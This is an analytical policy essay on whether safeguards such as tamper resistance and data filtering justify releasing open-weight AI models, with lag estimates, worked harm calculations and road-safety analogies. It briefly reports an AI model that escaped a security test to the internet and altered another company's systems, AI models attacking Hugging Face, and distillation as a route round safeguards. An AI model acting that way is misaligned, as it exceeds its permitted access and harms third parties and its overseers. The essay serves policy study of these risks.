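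Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* uses two Meta models to argue against the exemption for open-weight models. During a security test, a testing contractor's mistake let the closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, which would exempt the newer model from review. The exemption therefore gives companies an incentive to open their weights whether or not the safeguards work. That incentive is probably weak while reviews are voluntary, but it would be stronger if Congress made them mandatory and kept the exemption.

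China's government could stop its companies from publishing weights but has let them continue. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the government has not decided how to balance the two. It has published no safeguard test that a company could pass to get permission to release a model.

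Webster also suggests that Beijing has tolerated the releases because they have won Chinese companies users, investment and goodwill abroad, and because surveillance at home limits what dissidents could do with a downloaded model. The models also carry some political restrictions in their weights. A hacking threat to Chinese interests could change the government's mind, and its October proposal for export controls on AI hacking tools suggests that officials are at least thinking about such a threat.

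Several other bills in Congress bear on open weights less directly:

- The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of using Chinese ones. Its stated aims depend on where a model comes from.
- A House bill described by Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. That could work for a model on a company's servers, but not for copies on strangers' machines.
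- The contents page of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June, lists only a report on the security of model weights, data centers and open-source software.

### The case against restricting open weights

The release of Kimi K3 in July intensified the argument. The Trump administration considered action against open-source models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. On July 24, technology companies responded with a letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatory companies. OpenAI and Google signed late, and Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its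 business, and Amodei's July 27 statement was partly a reply.

The signatories argue that open weights let hospitals, factories, universities and small companies use advanced AI without paying the highest prices or depending on one supplier. Users also keep control of their data and models. The signatories add that competition among the companies that host and improve these models lowers prices for everyone. In their view, a restriction would immediately and certainly take away these benefits, while its safety benefit might never appear.

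A national ban also can't remove models that people have already downloaded or that foreign companies continue to publish. Amodei, who worries more about open weights than the signatories do, agrees that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop misuse by criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. If American developers stopped publishing, users abroad would probably turn to Chinese models, some of which have weak safeguards. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the United States is already losing ground to China because of fear of open models.

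Closed models also have dangers. The signatories warn that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure, and an episode in June supports their warning. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it turned the models off for customers worldwide. An organization running its own copy of an open-weight model would not have lost access so suddenly.

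Openness can also improve safety research. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many independent researchers will find flaws a single company misses. The history of tamper-resistant safeguards is good evidence for this. Qi et al. could expose the weaknesses of TAR and RepNoise because the developers had published the protected models. If those models had stayed private, policymakers might still be relying on the developers' original claims.

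In practice, making tamper resistance a strict condition of release could amount to a ban on capable open-weight models, because no published method has been shown to withstand a well-resourced attacker. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban in name while wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. That accusation is too strong for a proposal to test models and exempt less capable ones, but it would be fair against a rule that demanded permanent protection, because much of an open-weight model's value is that people can modify it.

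These arguments are strong against a general ban, and against restricting models no more dangerous than the ones already available to download. They are weaker for the first open-weight model to offer serious help with a biological weapon. Amodei points out that someone might be able to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defense could take years. Defenders can often fix software much faster, so giving everyone access may be a reasonable risk in hacking but not in biology. The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They favor protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but a release can't be undone, so protections that wait for harm would come too late to prevent the first disaster.

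Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells closed models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones, but those interests don't settle who is right. The letter opposes prohibition and "premature restrictions" but calls for rigorous evaluation, so the two sides are closer on testing than their public quarrel suggested. They disagree mainly about what should happen when a model fails the tests or the results are inconclusive.

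### Where a weak claim could pass

A poorly tested safeguard could satisfy most of these rules and proposals. The last column of the table gives a likely way it could satisfy each one, judging by how the rule or proposal is designed.

| Rule or proposal | Who judges the evidence | What passing changes | How a weak claim could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, usually with outside evaluators, then the AI Office | Less legal risk after publication | The developer tests a little fine-tuning and calls the result sufficient |
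| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers, for the largest developers | Less chance of penalties or an emergency order | Generous estimates of benefit outweigh a risk estimate based on weak attacks |
| Anthropic's mandatory testing | Not specified | The model meets a condition of release | Testers examine the model only as published |
| Hedlin's purchase commitment | The US government | The developer gets paid | Developers train their models to meet fixed criteria |
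| Manhattan Institute's trade | Independent evaluators | The company must publish, and keeps its antitrust protection | The schedule leaves too little time for determined attacks |
| California's SB 53 | No one before release | Nothing, since release needs no approval | The developer honestly reports a result from a poor test |

Deadlines are a particular problem for tests of tamper resistance. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that requires an evaluation by CAISI before release. It found that CAISI could not block a model and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the strength of such a requirement is limited by the agency's capacity. Asking a model questions is fairly quick, but thorough tampering tests like those of Hossain and colleagues take many trials. An agency short of staff would be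 tempted to cut those tests first.

Private verifiers might have more capacity, but the developer would choose them. To keep them honest, the FRONTIER Act would set conflict-of-interest rules and let the government revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. The bill would also shield verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes they failed to foresee, unless they committed willful misconduct. Losing a license would harm a verifier, but perhaps less than liability for a disaster would.

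Laws against false statements would apply more easily to deliberate deception than to poor science. The FRONTIER Act forbids developers from knowingly making inaccurate statements in their reports and excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. A developer who tested a safeguard with one attack that failed, believed the result and reported it accurately would probably break no rule, even if the same attack worked on the next attempt.

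Policy writers can also make claims stronger when they repeat them. *Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks*, a position paper written in a day, presents tamper resistance as a promising way to reduce systemic risks and credits TAR with keeping refusal scores high after an attack. TAR's developers had found only a small improvement in refusals. A commenter warned that words like "promising" could leave policymakers too optimistic about what developers can achieve in time. The paper's writers agreed and replied that nobody yet knows whether such safeguards are possible.

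## What spreads if the safeguard works as claimed?

If a safeguard against biological misuse holds, restoring the missing knowledge takes more resources than it is worth to anyone, but people who download the model still get everything else it learned. That includes general programming, the ability to carry out long projects with little supervision, and some of the engineering that goes into building new AI models. The safeguard does not slow the spread of these capabilities, which probably account for most of a leading model's commercial value.

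### What a downloader still gets

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a useful example because Moonshot removed security-related training data and kept the rest. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) compares the model with Kimi K3, using scores from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Test | What it covers | K3 | K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Realistic programming work at a command line | 13% | 67% |
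| AutomationBench-AA | Multi-step work in business software | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 47% | 52% |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific problems | 59% | 61% |
| CritPt | Physics problems | 23% | 25% |

The biggest gains came on tasks where a model has to act, check the result and correct its mistakes repeatedly. In the comparison in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the firm's overall index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. No open-weight model had previously come so close to the best closed models on that index.

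Moonshot AI also describes a long project in which K3.1 Pro built a simulator of human walking. Over 167 missions, the simulated person went from collapsing within seconds to walking for 11.2 seconds. Maier adds that the model found and corrected 36 errors in the shoulder-muscle calculations, but treats the project as an anecdote because Moonshot chose and ran it. The model also has clear weaknesses. On a test of scientific computing, it scored 38.1 in Moonshot's own comparison, against 63.3 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 68.1 for GPT-6 Astra.

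Of the capabilities the safeguard doesn't cover, skill at AI research has the widest consequences, because it helps people build other models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes a test in which models had up to 24 hours to speed up kernels, the small programs that do a model's heaviest calculations on graphics chips. K3 did about as well as Claude Fable 5. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel work. K3 also wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip, and Moonshot used the compiler to train a small language model.

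Outside tests partly support this picture. TMTPost's *全球RSI最新榜单* reports that the company hillclimb gave leading models 15 machine learning research tasks, with 48 hours and no internet connection. K3 came third, behind Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and its run cost $159, about a quarter as much as Fable 5.1's.

But even the best closed models are still limited as researchers. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) scored agents on 45 research tasks by how much of the gap they closed between a working baseline and a perfect result. An agent that raises a score from 11% to 74%, where 100% is possible, closes 71% of the gap. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average, 29.7%, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about the first stage of training. Someone who downloads K3.1 Pro therefore gets a very good engineering assistant that still needs people to decide what is worth trying.

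Few people can run a model with about three trillion parameters at home, so at first most users will use it through a hosting company. But the research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the leading models within a year or less (*Open-weight models*).

### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

A detail about a particular pathogen may appear in only a small share of scientific papers, and a model usually can't infer it from general biology. If the developer leaves those papers out of the training data, the rest of the data won't supply the detail.

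Finding a flaw in software is different because it relies on ordinary programming skill. The model reads code, follows what the program does with its input, notices a case the programmer overlooked, and writes a test for it, as good programmers do when they fix bugs. A developer could remove every text about hacking from the training data and still leave most of this skill in place. Removing the rest of the skill would ruin the model for programming.

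A simple calculation shows why general progress can outrun this kind of removal. Suppose a task has n ordinary steps, each with a chance g of success, and one specialized step with a chance s. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is

P = gⁿ · s.

On a harmful task with nine ordinary steps, an older model with g = 0.80 and full specialized knowledge (s = 1) succeeds 13% of the time. A newer model with g = 0.95 would succeed 63% of the time, or 32% if its developer halves s. Even though the safeguard worked as intended, the new model is more than twice as likely to succeed as the old one. Real tasks are messier, but K3.1 Pro followed the same pattern and solved 81% of Moonshot's exploit tasks after the removal. If a task depends on a missing fact that the model can't derive, however, s is close to zero and a higher g hardly helps.

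A user can also supply a fact that a filtered model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about dangerous biology well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The programmer who blogs as antirez still considers filtering a strong protection, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and would lack the deeper training needed to use that text. The limit on text is now much higher. K3.1 Pro accepts a million tokens, the length of several long books, and can use tools for hours. But antirez may still be right about fields where understanding a paper takes years of background, because a model without that background could misread what it finds.

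In hacking, the facts an attacker needs may not exist yet when the developer trains the model. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. The fixes were public, and removing training data could not have kept them from the model.

Precise removal also makes the model less useful to honest users in neighboring fields, and researchers have measured this loss less well than losses elsewhere. The general knowledge tests of TAR and filtering covered unrelated subjects, so a vaccine researcher can't learn from them how useful the model still is for immunology. A developer who removes a narrower range of knowledge keeps more of that usefulness but leaves an attacker more related knowledge to build on.

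### How far open-weight models trail

How much a release spreads depends on what people can already download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days before a model's weights came out a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

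Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on data from the research organization METR on the length of tasks that models can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can complete tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can.

| Estimate | Date | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
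| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall capability, average since January | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Overall capability of the best open-weight model | 93 days |

The estimates for hacking predate the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights. The UK AI Security Institute based its range on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, which require long planning, it matched a model almost seven months older. The institute warned that these results didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Less than five months after Anthropic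 announced Mythos Preview, the open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to it on an exploit test.

All these figures may make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests written after January 2025, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, intentionally or not. Raschka also points out that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

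### What one early release changes

While closed models keep improving, open-weight models' lag behind them grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops. Suppose a closed developer had trusted its safeguard and published the world's leading model on December 3, with only its knowledge of virology missing. The lag in programming and every other capability the safeguard didn't cover would have fallen from 93 days to zero, and would have taken about three months to grow back if nobody published anything better.

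On this simple view, a release induced by the safeguard gives the public a few months' head start, and then open models fall behind again. The history of open-weight models partly supports this view. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, recounts that Mixtral-8x7B brought open models closer to GPT-4 in December 2023, but GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o then pulled ahead again. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, calls this "perpetual catch-up".

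But other developers can build on the weights, and their work may outlast the head start. The post-training that turned K3 into K3.1 Pro raised its score on Artificial Analysis's index from 44 to 55 in about three months. Moonshot AI did this work itself, but anyone with enough computing power could have started from the published weights. A release also reveals a model's design. Moonshot credits changes in K3's design and training with making it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing into capability. Competitors can copy the design from the files, though they may still lack the training data and methods.

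People can also train another model on an open-weight model's outputs. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Claude Fable. If that is true, Anthropic's filters may have kept advanced hacking out of what K3 learned. A company that distills an open-weight model runs it on its own machines, where it faces no such filter and has no account that a provider could close.

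Distillation creates a problem even for a perfect safeguard. A developer could train its own model on unfiltered text, including dangerous biology, and then distill into it the programming and planning skills of a stronger, safeguarded model. The resulting model could combine those skills with the knowledge that the safeguard was supposed to keep separate from them. Nobody would have tampered with the safeguarded model, so any claim about its resistance to fine-tuning would still be true. How well this works would depend on how much skill the developer's model could absorb.

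### Who benefits from the same spread

The strongest practical argument for wider access comes from defenders. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies in the same article that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Hugging Face has skilled engineers, so its success is weak evidence that hospitals could defend themselves the same way.

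antirez is concerned with another group, the people who maintain open-source software. Closed developers give selected organizations early access to their most capable security models, and maintainers outside those programs can't find all the bugs they otherwise could. Well-funded attackers can meanwhile train an existing open-weight model for the purpose. A release that gives both sides the same tool may therefore help the maintainers more, at least if they have time to use it.

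The UK AI Security Institute warns about the risks of open weights but also values them because they help with privacy and outside research, and because no provider can alter or withdraw a model that users depend on. Open-weight models can also be cheap to run. In the institute's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the lowest price, a security team with a small budget could run many more tests, but a criminal could also make many more attempts.

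Mozilla argues for ownership with examples from outside Silicon Valley. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori under a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on a phone with no signal.

These benefits are real, but people can have a model that fits on a phone even if nobody publishes the world's strongest one. The benefit of an induced release includes only what people couldn't already do with existing open-weight models, just as its marginal risk excludes the harm those models already make possible. The extra benefit is probably largest in difficult work such as security and software engineering, where a few months of progress can make an unreliable tool useful.

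The argument about power is harder to settle. antirez thinks the greatest danger is that a few chief executives, whom nobody chose for the role, are making decisions for humanity. He also expects leaks from closed laboratories to be more dangerous than releases, because developers test open models before publishing them. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, takes nearly the opposite view. Scientific American quotes him describing a world dominated by open-weight models as "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI sells access to closed models, so his view warrants some caution.

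Open weights make users less dependent on the company that trained a model. They do less to reduce the concentration of computing power, because anyone running a model the size of K3.1 Pro still needs a large number of chips or a supplier who has them.

### When faster development is itself a cost

An induced release could cause harm even if nobody misuses the model. If AI brings serious risks, companies, governments and safety researchers need time to understand each new generation of models and respond, and faster progress leaves them less time. A safeguard that removes one dangerous subject can't make up for this, because it leaves intact the general capabilities that drive progress.

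Hacking is the clearest example. The UK AI Security Institute describes the time by which open-weight models lag behind closed ones as preparation time. During it, defenders can use the best closed systems to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without the controls. An early release shortens that time for everyone, including organizations that have not started preparing. Software updates already take longer to reach users than GLM-5.3 took to exploit the Firefox fixes.

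Competition could make the effect larger. According to Interconnects, once an openly licensed model can do a task, the cost of that task falls dramatically, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A closed developer that can no longer charge much for older abilities has a reason to release its next model sooner, perhaps with less testing. It could also invest less, since it has less time to earn back its costs. It is unclear which response is more common, but the current pace of releases suggests that cheap competition has not yet discouraged the leading developers.

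antirez objects that delay has victims too. Some people will die of diseases that faster AI research might have cured, and these deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can identify them in advance. This is a good reason to count the benefits of speed, though it applies best to systems that do medical research, and a release that speeds up all AI development also speeds up the kinds that worry him. He himself thinks AI could cause human extinction.

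An open-weight release probably also accelerates the most advanced work less than people expect. The leading laboratories already have better models than the released ones, and the results of Yi and Gosai suggest that even those better models can't yet do most research unaided. A release mainly helps companies that trail the leaders. The more likely harm is therefore that more developers will work close to the frontier. Any one of them could be careless, and all of them would have to take part if governments or companies ever wanted to slow AI development.

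## When does wider release cancel out the safeguard's benefit?

A safeguard can work and still increase total harm if a developer relies on it to release a much stronger model than they otherwise would have. A small calculation helps identify when this happens by comparing the harm the safeguard prevents with the harm the stronger model adds, allowing for the chance that the stronger model would have been released anyway.

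### Comparing two releases

Suppose a developer has a weaker model, A, and a stronger one, B. Without a safeguard it would publish A. Because it trusts a safeguard against biological misuse, it publishes B with that safeguard built in. Let h be the harm people would do with an unprotected model in the field the safeguard covers, and g the harm they would do with its uncovered capabilities. Both stand for expected harm over the whole time people use the weights, beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Let s be the share of h that the safeguard prevents over the same period. Publishing B does more harm than publishing A when

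(1 − s)h_B + g_B > h_A + g_A.

This example uses the invented values h_A = 10, g_A = 5, h_B = 40 and g_B = 10, in arbitrary units. Nobody can measure these quantities well, so the numbers only illustrate how the parts interact. Making h_B larger than h_A is reasonable because *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that more capable chat models also tend to know more that could help with weapons and hacking.

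Model A does 15 units of harm. For B to do no more than that, 40(1 − s) + 10 must be at most 15, so the safeguard has to prevent at least 87.5% of the harm in the field it covers. Preventing 75% would reduce that harm from 40 units to 10, the same as A's. The other 12.5 percentage points offset the five extra units from B's uncovered capabilities. If g_B were above 15, even a perfect safeguard would not be enough, because B's uncovered capabilities alone would do more harm than A does in total.

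The table gives the harm from each possible release when the safeguard prevents half the harm in its field.

| Release | Harm in the protected field | Harm from uncovered capabilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with the safeguard | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A without it | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| B with the safeguard | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| B without it | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The safeguard cuts B's harm from 50 to 30, but it also raises the harm of the release from 15 to 30, because the developer would otherwise have published A. Tests of safeguards measure only the first effect, since they compare one model with and without protection. Anyone deciding on the release also needs to compare the protected B with A.

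Putting the safeguard on A is the least harmful option in the table. With these numbers, B can never match it, because a perfect safeguard would leave 10 units of harm from B and only 5 from A.

But the sum leaves out benefits, which are the usual reason for publishing a stronger model. With s at 0.5, B would have to bring at least 20 more units of benefit than A to justify choosing it over a protected A. That is possible, given how much people can do with a better programming or research assistant. The sum shows only how large the extra benefits would have to be, not whether a release is worthwhile.

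It is easy to overestimate s because s covers the whole life of the weights. A safeguard might pass every test before release and work perfectly for six months, until someone shares a copy of the weights without it. If the harm would otherwise have been spread evenly over two years, s is only 0.25.

### If the stronger model was coming anyway

So far the developer would certainly have published A. Let q be the chance that it would have published B even without a safeguard. Expected harm without the safeguard is then 50q + 15(1 − q), or 15 + 35q. With a safeguard that prevents half the protected harm, B does 30 units. The safeguard therefore changes expected harm by

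30 − (15 + 35q) = 15 − 35q.

The safeguard adds 15 units of harm if the developer would never have published B unprotected, and removes 20 if the developer was certain to do so. These effects balance when q, the probability that the developer would have published B unprotected, is about 43%. Above that, the safeguard reduces expected harm.

The required strength also falls as q rises. In this example a safeguard breaks even when s = 0.875(1 − q), which is 70% if q is 0.2, about 44% if q is 0.5, and about 9% if q is 0.9. Even a weak safeguard is therefore worth adding to a model that would almost certainly be released without it. q is probably high for Moonshot and Z.ai, since both had already released leading models without waiting for better safeguards.

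Researchers who publish a method can't choose who uses it, so the effect of their work depends on the mix of developers who adopt it. Suppose ten developers each have a model like B. Eight would publish it with or without a safeguard, and two would publish A instead unless they trusted a safeguard. If all ten adopt a safeguard with s = 0.5, the eight each reduce harm by 20 units and the two each add 15, so total harm falls by 130.

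This result depends on the eight developers adopting the safeguard. A company willing to publish without a safeguard has less reason to pay for one. If only one of the eight adopts it, harm falls by 20 units at that company and rises by 30 at the two companies that changed their plans. The research would then have increased total harm by 10 units, even though most developers were going to publish anyway.

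Few companies would accept the loss of general ability that TAR causes unless they needed the safeguard to justify a release. Filtering training data has much smaller drawbacks, so companies that don't need such a justification are more likely to use it. A rule requiring a safeguard on every open release above some level of capability would also reach those companies, provided the rule didn't treat the safeguard as sufficient grounds for releasing a stronger model.

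### What happened with safer cars

People have argued about a similar problem in road safety for fifty years. According to the theory of risk compensation, people who feel better protected take more risks. In a lecture reviewing the research, Hedlund describes them as using up the added safety.

In 1966 the US government introduced its first car safety rules, which required seat belts and other devices in all vehicles. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that such regulation had "not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He told an interviewer in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that drivers had more accidents under the rules, but the accidents were less deadly, and the two effects canceled out. Peltzman also claimed that more deaths among people outside cars offset the lives saved inside them, according to Robertson's *A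 critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977).

Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect or none:

- Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, showed that reasonable changes to the statistical model greatly altered the result. Their own analysis suggested that the standards had saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s.
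- Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the direct benefits of the safety devices appeared to far outweigh it.
- Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that seat belts reduced deaths by less than the government had estimated, but found no significant evidence of riskier driving.
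- Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended that work to 2019. Laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5–9%. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not clearly rise, though a few versions of the analysis did find an increase.

Peltzman now calls the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work", but adds that critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response. So the car evidence is a poor basis for assuming that people always cancel out a safety measure's benefit, but it is a reason to measure their response rather than assume there is none.

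Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, explain why that measurement is difficult. Studies based on crash tests and accident reports suggest that wearing a seat belt cuts deaths by 40–60%, while studies of all drivers in a state suggest a figure nearer 10%. Riskier driving may explain some of the gap. Careful drivers are also likely to wear belts more often, which would make belts look more effective in accident reports than they are. A tampering test has the same limitation as a crash test. It can measure how much protection a safeguard gives once a model is public, but not how the safeguard changes which models become public.

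### When people use up the protection

People seem to respond to safety measures by taking more risk most when they have a lot to gain from it. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examined Formula One racing, where drivers became more reckless as their cars got safer. Between 1963 and 1973, safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. A racing driver can use the extra safety to drive faster and perhaps win, while a commuter gains little from arriving two minutes early.

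Health research also gives mixed results. King's College London's *Existing evidence suggests face coverings do not lead to false sense of security* reports that systematic reviews did not support fears that people have riskier sex after being vaccinated against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus, or while taking preventive HIV medicine. But *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) found that after mask orders, Americans spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and went to restaurants more. It was unclear whether transmission rose or fell as a result.

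AI developers are more like racing drivers than commuters, because they compete for users and investment, and the people deciding on a release know about the safeguard and can respond to it directly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind, and found that falling behind pushed them toward the riskier kind. It also cites earlier experiments on contests, in which people often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize.

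The implications for safeguards are unclear. A company that has fallen behind may use a weak claim to justify publishing a stronger model. But it may also be desperate enough to publish that model without a safeguard, which raises q and makes even a weak safeguard useful.

The size of the response matters as much as its existence. *Economic evaluation of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis among men-who-have-sex-with-men in England in 2016* works through a case in which preventive medicine stops 64% of infections and its users' exposure to HIV rises by 20%. The 20% is an assumption, not a measurement. The remaining risk is

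(1 − 0.64) × 1.2 = 0.432,

or 43.2% of the original. Exposure would have to rise by about 178% to cancel the benefit completely, and people rarely change their habits that much.

A developer's decision can easily be that large. When the developer in the example replaces A with B, the potential harm in the protected field rises from 10 to 40, an increase of 300%. The small effects in most car studies are only weak reassurance about open-weight models, because a developer that feels safer can publish an entirely different model, while a driver who feels safer might only go a little faster.

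### Why mistakes cost more with published weights

A developer can't take back published weights if its first estimate of s is wrong, whereas a driver who has become too bold can slow down and a government can repeal a rule that turns out badly.

Suppose the developer believes that its safeguard prevents 90% of the protected harm, but it prevents only 10%. The developer expects B to do 14 units of harm, and B actually does 46. If someone discovered the error a quarter of the way through the period and the developer could withdraw B, leaving people with A, total harm would be about 23 units, assuming that it accumulates evenly. But the developer can't withdraw published weights, so the total would stay at 46.

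A safeguard failure can also spread in a way that a seat belt failure can't, because someone who strips a model's safeguard can share the result with everyone. Economists could measure the effects of seat belt laws only because states adopted them at different times and there were many deaths to count. Nobody would want to evaluate biological safeguards by counting deaths, since even one disaster might be unacceptable.

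AI developers should be easier to deal with than drivers in one respect, though. No law can control how boldly millions of people drive, but only a few companies can train a leading model, and a government or a company's board can forbid a particular release. Offsetting is therefore not inevitable. A developer could commit to using safeguards on the models it already planned to publish, without letting those safeguards influence what it publishes next.

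### Does this research count as differential progress?

Differential technological development is the idea that people should speed up technologies that improve safety and hold back dangerous ones. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Applying it to AI research means judging whether a piece of work advances safety more than capability.

Some work described as safety research substantially improves both safety and capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call the unintended capability gains "capabilities externalities". For example, researchers may train a model to satisfy its users' preferences in order to make it better behaved. Users prefer clever answers, so the training also makes the model more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to report a method's effect on general capabilities as well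 as on safety, so that others can see whether the balance between the two has improved.

Ren, Mazeika and colleagues tested safety benchmarks for this concern. They gave each of 26 chat models a single general capability score based on a dozen standard tests, and checked whether models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on safety. If they do, a company can raise its safety score by building a bigger model, then present the result as safety progress. On MT-Bench, a test of how well a chatbot satisfies people, the correlation with capability was 78.7%.

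WMDP tests knowledge related to weapons and hacking. Ren and colleagues counted lower knowledge as safer, and found that safety scores correlated negatively with general capability, at −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for hacking. Ordinary progress makes these scores worse, so a developer has to act deliberately to improve them. Removing such knowledge therefore can't easily be capability research labelled as safety work, though this doesn't prove that any particular safeguard works. TAR even lowers general ability, so it is an unusually clear case of safety work without a direct gain in capability.

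But these tests measure only the model. They would give the same result whether a developer used the safeguard on a model it was about to publish or used it to justify publishing one it had kept private. In the second case, the research gives more people access to existing capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika's own approach supports counting this effect, because they urge researchers to consider indirect causes of harm, including competitive pressure within an industry.

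They also discuss the objection that safety work will create a false sense of security and lead companies to deploy models earlier. In 2022 they replied that many companies clearly lacked credible safety efforts, but that the field should be on guard in future. That answer was reasonable when few developers could point to much safety work, but it is less reassuring now that some cite such work when they announce a release. The worked example also shows that earlier deployment can do harm even without a false sense of security, since a developer could describe a safeguard with s = 0.5 accurately and still do more harm by releasing B.

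Wei Dai's 2025 essay *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* makes the broader argument. Some dangers are "legible": company leaders and officials understand them and are unlikely to allow deployment until they are solved. Solving them brings deployment forward and leaves less time to work on the dangers that leaders don't understand. Work on legible problems may therefore have little value or even do harm, and helping leaders see the problems they are missing may be better. Biological misuse is fairly legible. One reader who had been considering protection against AI-assisted biological, chemical and nuclear threats responded that the essay had slightly reduced how much they cared about such protection.

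Many replies question whether leaders wait for solutions. One points out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Another commenter distrusts any argument that people should avoid doing something good because others will respond badly. Wei Dai answers that the usual objection to capabilities research has the same form, since a more capable AI also does damage only if someone deploys it carelessly.

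Much of this disagreement is about q. If leaders hold back a model until they see a solution, q is low and the solution brings the release forward. If they would publish regardless, q is high and the solution only makes the release safer. Each description probably fits some companies, so it would be a mistake to judge all legible safety work the same way.

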